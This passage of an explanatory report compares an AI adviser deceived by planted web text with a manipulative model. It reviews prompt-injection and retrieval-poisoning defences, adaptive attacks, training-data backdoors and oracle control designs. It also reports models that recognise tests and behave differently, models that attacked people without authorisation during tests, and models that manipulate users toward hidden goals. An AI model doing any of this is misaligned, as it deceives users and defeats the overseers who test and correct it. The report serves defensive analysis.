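| DRIFT, screening only | Removes suspicious text | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT, full version | Also checks each action against a plan | 7.0% | 88.9% |
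| Progent | Limits actions with a written policy | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| ARGUS | Requires support for an action in the request or in unsuspicious text | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| CaMeL | Requires key values to come from trusted sources | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Plans and policies added little because the task usually required the same kind of action as the harmful one. For example, the agent is supposed to issue a refund, and only the amount is wrong. With the two closely examined models, Progent and the full version of DRIFT blocked fewer than 10% of the harmful actions the agents attempted.

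CaMeL had by far the lowest rate of successful attacks, but its agents completed only 13.3% of the tasks when nobody was attacking, possibly because the tasks often depend on values that the agent has to find in other people's messages. An agent that rarely finishes anything also has fewer chances to do harm. For every 100 tasks that the agents completed under attack, about 9 attacks succeeded with CaMeL, 7 with DRIFT's screening and 20 with no defence. This comparison is crude, since some attacks succeeded in runs where the agent failed at its task, but it suggests that CaMeL's low attack rate overstates its advantage. The researchers also adapted the defences and wrote CaMeL's rules for these tasks themselves, so the original systems might do better.

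A simpler measure did fairly well in an additional test. The researchers told the models which sources were most authoritative in each setting, for example that platform policies outrank claims by buyers and sellers. The attack success rate fell to 8.9%, and the agents completed 99.3% of the tasks when there was no attack. The instructions stated the principle the researchers had used to build the cases, so they may work less well elsewhere. The utility could still tell its system that signed offers settle the prices, regardless of what people write about them on a forum.

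### What carries over from actions to advice

Marking and screening change what the system reads, so they can protect an answer as well as an action. In 38 of the 90 cases, the harm was in text that the agent wrote, such as an email or a note on a dispute. These cases are the closest to advice. With DRIFT's screening, attacks succeeded in 6.7% of runs on them, compared with 6.6% of runs where the harm was in something like an amount or a recipient. Screening seems to work about equally well for both.

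Checks on actions carry over much less well. In the cases with harmful text, too, only 1.9% of attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but the agents there sent or filed the text with a software tool, so CaMeL had an action to stop. The utility's system only shows its answer to the staff, so there is no such action to stop.

The averages may understate how dangerous open demands are to an undefended adviser. Without a defence, attacks on the objective succeeded 22.9% of the time when the harm was in text and 9.4% when it was in a specific value. This could be because a misleading sentence can fit easily into an otherwise correct email, while an amount has to match a record exactly, but the two groups of cases also involved different tasks.

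The rates are poor estimates for the utility. Each benchmark case had a record or procedure that contradicted the planted claim, and the user had told the agent where to look. When the two closely examined models openly resisted an attack, they cited that record or procedure about 99% of the time. The utility's question about suppliers has no such record, so its system would often lack the evidence that protected these agents. On the other hand, the benchmark put the planted text where the agent had to read it, while the utility's system would read the forum thread from C's agent only if a search found it.

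### Restricting who can write to the store

An organisation can also stop outsiders from changing the material. It lists the people who can write to a store of documents or data, and the software that copies material into it automatically. It then removes write access from those that only need to read, and logs the changes made by the rest. This protects answers as well as actions, because a false record can't affect either if it never enters the store.

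*Oracle Poisoning* examined this defence and five others. The "oracle" in its title is the database that the AI agents consulted, not the AI itself. It was a map of a company's software with about 42 million entries. In the main test, nine models received three invented entries, including one describing a safety check that did not exist. When the researchers asked whether the software was protected against a common kind of attack, the models accepted the false check in all 269 valid trials.

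Three of the models always rejected a forged entry with a suspicious name, but accepted one that followed the company's naming style and cited a security standard. When the researchers asked three models for an open assessment instead of a yes or no, acceptance fell to between 3% and 55%. This was mostly because they hedged, so the lower figures don't mean that the models had noticed the forgery.

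| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Read-only access for the AI's connection to the database | Closes that route completely, but leaves other ways to write |
| Showing the model earlier versions of the data | Exposed new entries; models still accepted 97–100% of changes to existing ones |
| Letting the model consult a second source | Acceptance fell from 100% to 0–25% |
| Asking the model whether somebody could have forged the specific entry | Models caught 97–100% of forgeries |
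| Asking the model in general terms to be critical | Models caught 73–100% of forgeries, but raised false alarms about clean data just as often |
| Standing instructions to distrust outside data | No effect |

Read-only access is easy to set up and works with any model. It mattered here because the connection that let the AI read the database also let users change it. But somebody who can corrupt the software that fills the database doesn't need that connection. If the utility's system automatically saves forum threads to the company's files, C's agent can write to those files by posting on the forum.

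The utility can control its own shared drive, its mailbox rules and the notes its assistant saves, but not who posts on a public forum. The closest it can come is to exclude the forum, which also means losing the first-hand experience people share there.

The second source may be the most useful of these defences for advice. The models could search the program code, which lacked the invented safety check, and most of them pointed out the contradiction. To avoid this, an attacker would also have had to corrupt the code, which is normally much harder. The test was small, with only ten trials for each of three models, but the second source gave a very clear result.

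A model may keep believing a claim even when a second source has no record of it. In another test, a model looked for the safety check in the company's work records and didn't find it, but kept its conclusion, saying that not all changes appear in such records. A missing entry is strong evidence only if the source should contain it. If A has to report every controller failure to a regulator, the absence of the alleged failure from the register is a good reason to doubt the forum post, but a web search that finds no news about one small plant is not.

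The specific critical question worked because the person asking it already suspected the right entry. Without that suspicion, a general question asking the model to be more critical only made it doubt everything. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the general question raised an alarm about every answer, whether poisoned or clean.

### Answering from each source separately

When a system reads all its sources together, one planted passage can affect the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping the sources apart. The software gives the model one passage at a time and collects a separate answer for each. If a passage doesn't help with the question, the model answers "I don't know", and the software ignores that answer. It then combines the remaining answers using a rule that limits how much any one can count.

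For a question with a fixed list of answers, the rule can be a majority vote. Suppose the utility asks which supplier's controllers are most reliable, and that eight sources favour A and two favour B. An outsider who corrupts a source that favours A takes one vote away from A and can give it to B. After two corrupted sources, A still leads by six votes to four. After three, the vote is tied at five each. In general, if $a$ sources favour the leading answer and $b$ favour the next one, corrupting any $k$ sources can't change the result as long as

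$$a-k > b+k$$

With eight votes against two, this holds for $k = 2$ but not for $k = 3$. Each passage counts for only one vote, however cleverly the outsider writes and however much the outsider knows about the system. C's agent would find it harder, because C starts with no votes and he would have to corrupt four of A's sources to tie at four votes each.

Adding new pages can be as effective as altering old ones. If the system always reads ten pages, two new pages push out the two lowest-ranked. In the worst case, both favoured A, and the vote is again six to four.

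Xiang and colleagues tested the guarantee on older, small models, and it held for a large share of questions. With ten passages, one of them malicious, Mistral-7B was certain to answer 71% of multiple-choice questions correctly, whatever the malicious passage contained, compared with 81% when there was no attack. For questions with short written answers, the guaranteed share was only 26% to 38%, depending on the model, the questions and the method of combining answers. The guarantee disappeared when five of the ten passages were malicious.

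Free text is harder because software can't easily count votes when answers such as "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" say the same thing in different words. Xiang and colleagues offer two solutions. In the first, the model answers from each passage separately, and the software counts how many answers contain each keyword. The model then writes its final answer from the keywords that pass a threshold, without seeing the passages again. In the second, the model predicts the next word of the answer from each passage separately, and the software adds up the probabilities, so no single passage can dominate the choice.

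Keywords leave out much of what a board needs to know. "A", "C", "failure" and "maintenance" could all pass the threshold without showing whose controllers failed. The threshold also removes true information that only one source reports. If only one page mentions C's expensive maintenance contract, the vote could delete the fact that would have shown that the forum thread was slanted.

Recommendations pose a further problem because they may need more information than any single source contains. C's price is in its offer, the maintenance cost is in a draft contract, and the failures are in other plants' records. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage could answer, and they suggest splitting harder ones into parts. The utility could have the AI answer factual questions from each source separately and leave the final comparison to people.

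Voting also needs enough honest sources. Xiang and colleagues argue that even a person who relied only on the passages couldn't answer reliably unless the useful honest ones outnumbered the malicious ones. A question about one small plant, with only a single forum post to go on, doesn't meet that condition. The votes must also be independent. C's agent can get five votes by opening five forum accounts if the software treats their posts as five sources.

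A later method, *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), uses distances between texts instead of a vote. It represents each small combination of passages as a point, placing texts with similar meanings close together. It then finds the smallest ball that is centred on one of these points and contains more than half of them, and builds the model's input from the combination at the centre. The researchers calculate a limit on how far a few planted passages can shift that input. On one set of questions with 20% of the passages poisoned, attacks succeeded 1% of the time and accuracy was 71%.

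This method still depends on a clean majority, although it counts combinations instead of sources. If the software retrieves $K$ passages, of which $\varepsilon$ are poisoned, and groups them in sets of $n$, it needs

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

Ten passages form 45 pairs. Two poisoned passages leave 28 clean pairs, which is a majority, but three leave only 21. The limit is therefore two poisoned passages, the same as in the vote of eight against two. The guarantee also covers only distance in meaning, not truth. "A's controllers failed" and "A's controllers never failed" can be close by that measure, even though a board would reach opposite conclusions from them.

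### Whether any defence can be complete

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian support their claim that no fixed rule can stop every attack with a proof about two situations that look identical to the system. In both, the same email asks for a refund and mentions the head of department's approval, but the approval is real in one and invented in the other. The system has the same information both times, so it must pay with the same probability $p$. It then carries out the attack with probability $p$ and blocks the legitimate payment with probability $1-p$:

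$$p + (1-p) = 1$$

When the system can't tell two situations apart, any change that reduces one error increases the other by the same amount, and at least one of the errors has a probability of one half or more. This applies only to such pairs of situations, so it doesn't mean that half of all attacks succeed.

The best reply is that many such pairs can be told apart once the system can check a claim. A digital signature can show who sent an email, and a call to the head of department can confirm the approval. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that their proof doesn't show that an indistinguishable pair exists in every deployment, and that a trusted verifier would remove the ambiguity. But they answer that each check covers only some claims, while an attacker can keep inventing new ones.

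This is more serious when there are many claims to check. An agent that handles thousands of emails a day can't phone someone about each one, whereas the utility is buying only one control system and can investigate every important claim about the three suppliers. The argument is therefore much stronger against unattended agents than against a board with time to make enquiries. It is somewhat stronger against the board when a claim can't be checked in time, as with a prediction about spare parts in ten years.

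Their experiments give a separate reason to be cautious about defences that do well in tests. Ordinary emails with a false claim of permission got an email assistant to send an unauthorised reply in 0.67% of cases. When another model could revise each email over many attempts, with feedback on how the assistant had responded, the rate rose to 96.7%. That attacker had far more information than C's agent is likely to have. But emails developed against one model also worked unchanged against others, in 63.3% to 92.6% of cases, so an outsider could practise on one system and then attack another.

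An adviser can attribute a claim it can't verify to its source, an option that an agent deciding on a payment often lacks. Suppose the forum post about A's controllers is true in one situation and invented in the other, and the system can't tell which situation it is in. If it can only state the failure as fact or leave it out, the proof applies in full. But it can also say that an anonymous forum user reported the failure and that no other source confirms it. That wording is accurate in both situations, so the system can use it every time without making either error. The board still has to decide how much weight to give the report, and it can't tell the two situations apart either unless somebody calls the plant before the vote.

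## A deceived adviser and a manipulative one compared

Suppose the staff do call the other plant before the vote and learn that A's controllers never failed there. They now know that the recommendation of C rested on a false claim, but not how the claim got into the answer. The system may have been misled by a forum post, or its training may lead it to favour C. If the forum post was the cause, they can block the page and go on using the system, but if the training was, they need a different system.

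### Six differences

| | Honest system deceived by an outsider | Manipulative model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the aim comes from | A person outside, such as C's agent | The model's training or standing instructions |
| What the manipulator knows about the operator | What anyone could find out | Whatever the staff type or store |
| Adapting during a conversation | The text is fixed once the system has read it | The model can answer each objection |
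| Questions affected | Those for which the system reads the planted text | Possibly all of them |
| Rivals pushing the other way | A's agent can plant text too | None within the same conversation |
| Effect of a more capable model | Often better at rejecting suspicious text | Better at persuading and at hiding it |

When staff object, it matters whether the aim of promoting C is the agent's or the model's. If they tell an honest system that the failure never happened, it should drop the claim and may well recommend A. A manipulative model can concede the point and find another argument for C. If staff have also told it that their budget runs out in March, it can use the deadline to urge them to sign quickly. C's agent can't use the deadline this way because he doesn't know about the budget and can't see the conversation.

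His post also affects only answers about control systems. A manipulative model could also slant what it tells the utility about pipes, pumps and staffing, and what it tells every other utility that uses it.

Competition limits the outsider more than it limits the model, since A's agent can post a reply or a lie of his own. But two opposing lies don't produce an accurate answer. The supplier whose agent posts most may win, and B could lose because its staff post nothing. On a question about one small plant, perhaps nobody will reply.

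Greater capability seems to help an honest system resist manipulation, though the evidence is uneven. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of safety tests on AI models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, planted instructions compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The two models differ in training as well as capability, so capability may explain only part of the gap.

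False facts are harder to reject than planted orders. Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* describes a test in which nine models bought presents from lists of ten products. One listing was an obvious fake, with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price at most a quarter of the others'. The top models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI bought it in 0%, 16% and 22% of trips, respectively. The six cheaper models bought it about half of the time, and the middle tier did no better than the cheapest. On 315 occasions a model wrote that a deal looked suspicious, and on 137 of those it bought the fake anyway. A careful model can notice a $6 candle among $30 ones, but a plausible report of a controller failure contains far fewer signs that it is false.

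With a manipulative model, the same progress works against the operator. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports Anthropic's finding that its models sometimes recognised a test and changed their behaviour. The company thinks this may happen more often than researchers can detect. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every check a utility makes before buying it.

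### Models that steer people without an outsider

Most experiments on manipulative models give the model its aim, as the bookshop experiment did, but they can still show which methods it chooses when nobody tells it to manipulate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested this with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave a view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of cards, which were also slanted. In one version of the chat, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. In the other, it had the same kind of goal but no such instructions, and its developers had told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

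The researchers looked for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one when it had instructions to use them. The figure was 8.8% when the model had a goal but no such instructions, so it sometimes used manipulative tactics without being told to. The model had a goal in every chat, so the experiment doesn't show whether Gemini would have tried to steer people without one.

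More manipulative tactics did not reliably change more minds. On public policy, both versions of the model influenced people more than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. On investments, the version with manipulative instructions was better at strengthening views people already leaned towards. On supplements, it was better at reversing people's preferences. For the utility, this means an adviser may influence a board about as much with calm, selective arguments as with scare stories, and an honest system produces calm arguments from a slanted thread.

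An experiment on expert judgement supports this. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) tested the assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. The underlying paper, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes 50 professional analysts who used a coding agent to study a fictional farm co-operative's advisory programme. The analysts made four choices about method and then recommended keeping or ending the programme. For each decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option.

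On the four choices of method, the analysts followed the agent 86% of the time, where 50% would mean it had no influence. Wright (2026) adds in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that analysts who had already taken the side opposite the agent's switched in 60% of cases. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Wright notes that the analysts knew statistics but not farming, so experienced farmers might have resisted more.

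No outsider was involved, and the agent told no lies. The researchers had given it a bias, but training could produce a similar one by accident, without anyone knowing. Herdagdelen and colleagues chose decisions that had no right answer. The supplier question is partly of this kind, which makes the board's position worse than it looks, because members who follow the system may sincerely remember the decision as their own.

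Other tests come closer to measuring a manipulative tendency that nobody gave the model. Gray Swan lists scores for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen of 30.7% on "dark patterns", a term for manipulative design, and 17.0% on sycophancy, or flattering agreement. Such scores depend heavily on what the testers count as manipulative, and they don't measure whether anyone acted differently. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked real people and organisations during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. That is evidence of models harming people without authorisation, but an attack by a system that takes actions is different from slanted advice. People are vulnerable to an adviser that does try to manipulate them, as *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues,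 2025) concluded from a randomised experiment with 233 participants.

Researchers have long known that training could produce such a tendency if developers reward a model whenever a person approves of its answer, because this rewards convincing errors along with good answers. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that such training made a model's wrong answers more convincing to people checking them under time pressure, without making the model better at the tasks. This is close to manipulation, even though nobody asked for it. Unlike C's agent, a model trained this way would tend to favour whichever supplier the staff already liked.

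### Is the outsider the lesser danger?

The table of differences suggests that C's agent is less dangerous than a manipulative model. He has to get his post into the search results, knows little about the board and can't reply to its questions. He influences few decisions and leaves behind a page that somebody may find. Once the staff know about the page, they can block it, and the rest of the system's answers remain as good as before. A manipulative model has none of these handicaps, and an operator who discovers that a model is manipulative has reason to doubt everything it has ever recommended.

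The opposing argument is that the board can't see any of the differences in the table, because it reads only the answer. Both systems can give the same recommendation, with the same reasons and links, and the utility then buys the same inferior controllers. The deceived adviser's honesty even helps the outsider, because a system with nothing to gain passes any check for bias.

The two arguments are compatible. Across all the questions people ask, a widely used manipulative model would almost certainly do more harm than any one outsider. But on a single expensive purchase, an outsider who gets his text into the answer can do as much damage as the model could, and he will choose that purchase because it is expensive. Planting text is also already common, since companies now try to get assistants to recommend them. There is much less evidence that deployed models pursue their own aims when giving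 advice. A utility deciding what to check this year should therefore worry more about outsiders.

### Asking again without the source

Staff who suspect the forum thread can run a removal test. They block the thread, ask the system the same question in a fresh conversation with everything else unchanged, and compare the answers. If the recommendation of C depends on the thread, the system should recommend C less often without it.

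One repeat is not enough, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the system recommends C in 49% of runs when the thread is in its input and 20% when it isn't, as in the earlier example built on STORM's figures. A second run would not recommend C about half the time, even if the staff removed nothing. With 10 runs of each version, they would expect about 5 recommendations of C with the thread and 2 without it, a gap that chance could easily produce. With 50 runs of each, they would expect about 24 and 10, which is much stronger evidence.

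A clear difference shows that the thread influenced the answer, but the thread may still be true, since a true report of a controller failure should also change the recommendation. Either way, the staff now know which page to investigate.

Researchers use the same comparison in experiments. Search Engine Journal reran every shopping trip without the fake listing, and the models then chose the best-rated genuine product 78% of the time. Wang and colleagues kept the task, the user and the product facts the same in each pair of runs and changed only the supplier's text. Both teams knew exactly what to remove because they had planted it.

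The removal test can't expose a bias in the model. If training has made the system recommend C in 60% of runs whatever it reads, it will still do so after the staff block the thread. The coin-flip agents would also have passed, because their preferences weren't in any document. To look for such a bias, staff can give the same documents to another developer's model, and they can swap the names of A and C throughout the documents. If the system still recommends the company called C when C has A's record, it is responding to the name.

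| What influenced the answer | Remove the suspected page | Give the same pages to another model |
|---|---|---|
| One planted page | The answer changes | The answer may stay the same |
| A bias in the model | The answer stays the same | The answer changes, unless the other model shares the bias |
| Several planted pages with the same claim | The answer stays the same unless staff remove all of them | The answer may stay the same |

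The sources may be at fault even if removing one page doesn't change the answer. If three of the ten pages the system read repeat the invented failure, removing any one of them leaves two. Staff who didn't know which three to remove would have to try up to 120 combinations, or 6,000 runs at 50 runs each. Removing each of the ten pages in turn would take 500 runs, but would reliably find only a page that changed the answer by itself.

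Even a well-chosen removal can fail. When staff block the thread, the search may return a blog that copied it. A note saved from an earlier conversation may also contain the claim. And if the thread caused harm by leaving out C's maintenance contract, the system still has to find the contract somewhere else after staff block the thread.

### Several systems and one shared page

Operators could also put the question to several systems and act only if they agree. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong expects this to work even on machines that might lie, if the operators use slightly different oracles and prevent them from communicating. A lie then succeeds only if all the oracles happen to tell the same one. If they have different motives and don't know each other's, the truth is the only answer they can all expect the others to give. Armstrong considers this a rare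 case in which restricting an oracle's input would be useful.

The argument works only if liars can't coordinate. But honest systems that read the same forum thread can all pick up the same false claim without coordinating. STORM and Co-STORM, for instance, shared 37 recurring pages in the experiments described earlier.

Suppose that each of three systems repeats the lie about A's controllers 30% of the time. If they do so independently, the chance that all three repeat it is

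$$0.3^3 = 0.027$$

or 2.7%. Now suppose that the lie is on one page, that the page reaches all three systems together 60% of the time, and that each system then repeats the lie half of the time. Each one still repeats it in 30% of cases, but the chance that all three do is

$$0.6 \times 0.5^3 = 0.075$$

or 7.5%, nearly three times as high. With five systems, the figures are about 0.24% and 1.9%, so the gap grows as the utility adds systems. An operator who tested each system separately would find the same 30% in both situations and could easily assume the lower risk.

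Comparing systems still helps in the second situation. When the first system repeats the lie, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the other two does not, compared with 91% if the systems are independent. The staff then have a disagreement to investigate, although honest systems also disagree for many innocent reasons. Giving the systems different sources would help more than giving them different personalities. One could read only the signed offers and the regulator's register, while another searches the open web.

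A manipulative model would be easier to catch by comparing its answers with those of other systems if those systems came from developers with different interests. Three products built on the same underlying model would share its bias, just as three honest systems can all be misled by the same web page.

### Clearing the system's memory

Armstrong also suggested resetting an oracle after each run, which would prevent it from carrying out some long-term plans. This protects an operator from a manipulative model that tries to win the staff's trust in March to use it in June, because by June the model would have no record of what it did in March.

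Resetting also deletes planted notes, such as one that lists the control engineers' forum as an authoritative source. But the thread is still on the web, and the next time somebody asks about suppliers, the system can fetch it, with the same chance of using it as before. If an automatic process has copied the thread to the utility's shared drive, the staff have to clear the drive as well.

A reset doesn't change the people who use the system. In Oberman's model, reliance is a property of the user, so staff who have stopped checking the answers still won't check them after a reset. A reset can also destroy evidence if it erases the record of which pages the system read, which staff need to run a removal test later. Staff should keep that record where the system doesn't load it.

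### Narrow answers

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes designs meant to be safe even if the oracle is extremely intelligent and has the goal of escaping. One design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a list of answers that people have judged safe in advance. It should also aim to maximize only its reward for the current question, because otherwise it might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

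Two oracles can create the same problem. Suppose people consider any message of up to five bits safe, but the question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes ten bits. The operators might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. If they can't verify the first half before reading the second, the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message.

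In this design, an answer is safe if it won't lead anybody to release the machine. That doesn't protect against an outsider who only wants the answer to be "C". A short list of answers prevents a frightening story or a long argument from reaching the board, but it also removes the reasons and sources that the staff would need to check the choice.

The counterfactual oracle keeps long answers and removes the motive to manipulate. Suppose the utility asks how many times a plant with C's controllers will stop unexpectedly next year. In a small share of cases, chosen at random, software hides the answer from everybody, waits for the year to pass and scores the prediction against the real number. In all other cases the oracle gets no reward, and staff read its answer only after it has shut down. The reward is

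$$R = I_E\,S(F,o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the software hides the answer and 0 if it doesn't, $F$ is the true number of stops and $o$ is the prediction. The score $S$ could be $-(F-o)^2$, which is highest on average when the oracle reports its honest expectation. Since it earns nothing when people read its answer, persuading them can't increase its reward. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, later argued that a system trained simply to predict the next item in a sequence could use the same idea without any reward function.

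The predictions describe what would happen if nobody read them, so they can be wrong when somebody does. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies, where publishing a prediction changed the profit. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. This difference would matter little when predicting the number of stops at a plant, since predicting that a controller will fail doesn't make it fail more often.

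The design also depends on the scoring system being secure. A commenter in *problems with counterfactual oracles* asked how anyone could secure it against a superintelligence. If the oracle expected somebody to take over the scoring and give it full marks, it would have a motive to help that person.

None of this prevents the oracle from believing a planted post. C's agent succeeds if the oracle expects fewer stops than C's controllers will really have, even if the oracle has no motive of its own. The scoring could help over time, because an oracle that often gave too much weight to forum posts would earn lower scores and could learn to discount them. But the scoring would probably miss a single post about a single purchase. If the software hides one answer in 20, there is a 95% chance that it never scores this answer, and otherwise the score arrives a year later. An employee who can delete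 stops from the plant's log can also corrupt the scoring.

When an oracle's answer is hard to judge, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest comparing it with a random alternative. If the oracle chose a research project, people could fund that project and another picked at random, and see which does better. Similarly, the utility could install C's controllers at one pumping station and a randomly chosen rival's at another. This would test the recommendation on real pumps, whether an outsider or the model had corrupted it. But the test would be slow and expensive, and the two stations might differ for reasons unrelated to the controllers.

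*Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) tested whether limiting a system to fixed choices protects it from planted text. It studied Jev, a model that writes no text and only assigns probabilities to actions on a list. In each of 510 cases, Jev received a harmless request and a document containing a planted order. It usually had three options: finish the task, use the same software tool again, or carry out the order. It chose the order in nine cases, or 1.8%. Adding a command to disregard its earlier instructions reduced this to zero, although such commands have made attacks on some text-writing models more effective.

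The researchers then let an attacker program revise each planted text 24 times, using Jev's reported probabilities as feedback. The highest probability it found for the planted order averaged 8.4%, up from 4.3%, but the number of successful cases rose only to 18, or 3.5%. Wu and Lim sorted the cases by how close the decision had been before the revisions and by how much of the document the attacker had written.

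| | Planted text within a longer document | Planted text as most of the document |
|---|---|---|
| Close decision, or already going the attacker's way | 12 of 12 succeeded | 1 of 1 succeeded |
| Clear decision | 1 of 468 succeeded | 4 of 29 succeeded |

The top row is less alarming than it looks, because nine of the 18 attacks had already worked before any revision. All 13 successes within longer documents also involved the same planted order, a request for an emergency dispatch. The researchers call the analysis exploratory.

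Still, the utility's question has both risky features. The three suppliers may be closely matched, and one forum thread may be most of what the system can find about failures at a small plant. The low overall rates are also a poor guide because the planted instruction in Jev's cases usually had nothing to do with the user's request, so the model could reject it as irrelevant. But choosing C is a reasonable answer to a question about suppliers, and C's agent can influence that answer with false facts, without planting any instructions.

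### When the outsider and the model both contribute

An outsider may be able to make the model itself manipulative by planting text where developers collect their training data. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in October 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents could create a hidden trigger in models of several sizes. Their trigger only made the models write gibberish, which is much simpler than a lasting preference for one supplier. But if somebody trained in such a preference, the system would count as a manipulative model, even though the aim came from an outsider. It could use everything it knew about the staff and answer their objections. Blocking pages and clearing notes would not remove the preference, because it would be in the model's parameters. The utility would need a different model, and the developer would have to find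 the poisoned documents and train again.

C's agent would probably find this a poor method, because he would have to wait for a new model and couldn't know whether its developer had kept his documents. A state or a large company with a permanent interest in what people believe could wait that long.

A model can also produce manipulative text without having any aim. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor that infers what sort of world would have produced the text so far and then continues it. If the text looks like the start of a sales pitch, the most likely continuation is more of the pitch. The predictor imitates an author who wants the utility to buy C's controllers, but it has no such aim itself, and the author may not exist.

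Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a predictor that imitates a hostile AI. They compare it to a person doing their best to mimic a malign superintelligence, who shouldn't be trusted either, even if their abilities are ordinary. Labels on the text only partly solve the problem, since somebody can fake a web address or a byline. C's agent could exploit a predictor by writing his post so that an enthusiastic recommendation seems the natural way to continue. The removal test would then work, because removing the post would stop the imitation. It would fail if the staff had caused the imitation themselves, for example by asking why C is the best choice. The theory may not describe current advisers well, because developers train them further after the prediction stage, and Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether such models still behave as predictors.

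A supplier who plants text can also use the model's own persuasive skill, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. The supplier provided only the aim, while the assistant drew on its knowledge of the user and adapted its arguments during the conversation. These are two of the main advantages that a manipulative model has over an outsider. In the longer conversations, the assistant kept supporting the supplier's goal in 31.3% of its replies to a user who had just resisted, compared with 20.8% without the planted text. The share of conversations in which it supported the goal again after the user responded rose from 28% to 44%. These figures are rough because each condition had only 25 simulated conversations.

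The removal test works here because the assistant loses the aim when it no longer reads the text. Testing the model by itself before buying it would not reveal the aim, because the model has none until a supplier gives it one. The staff would have to test it with the kind of material suppliers write.
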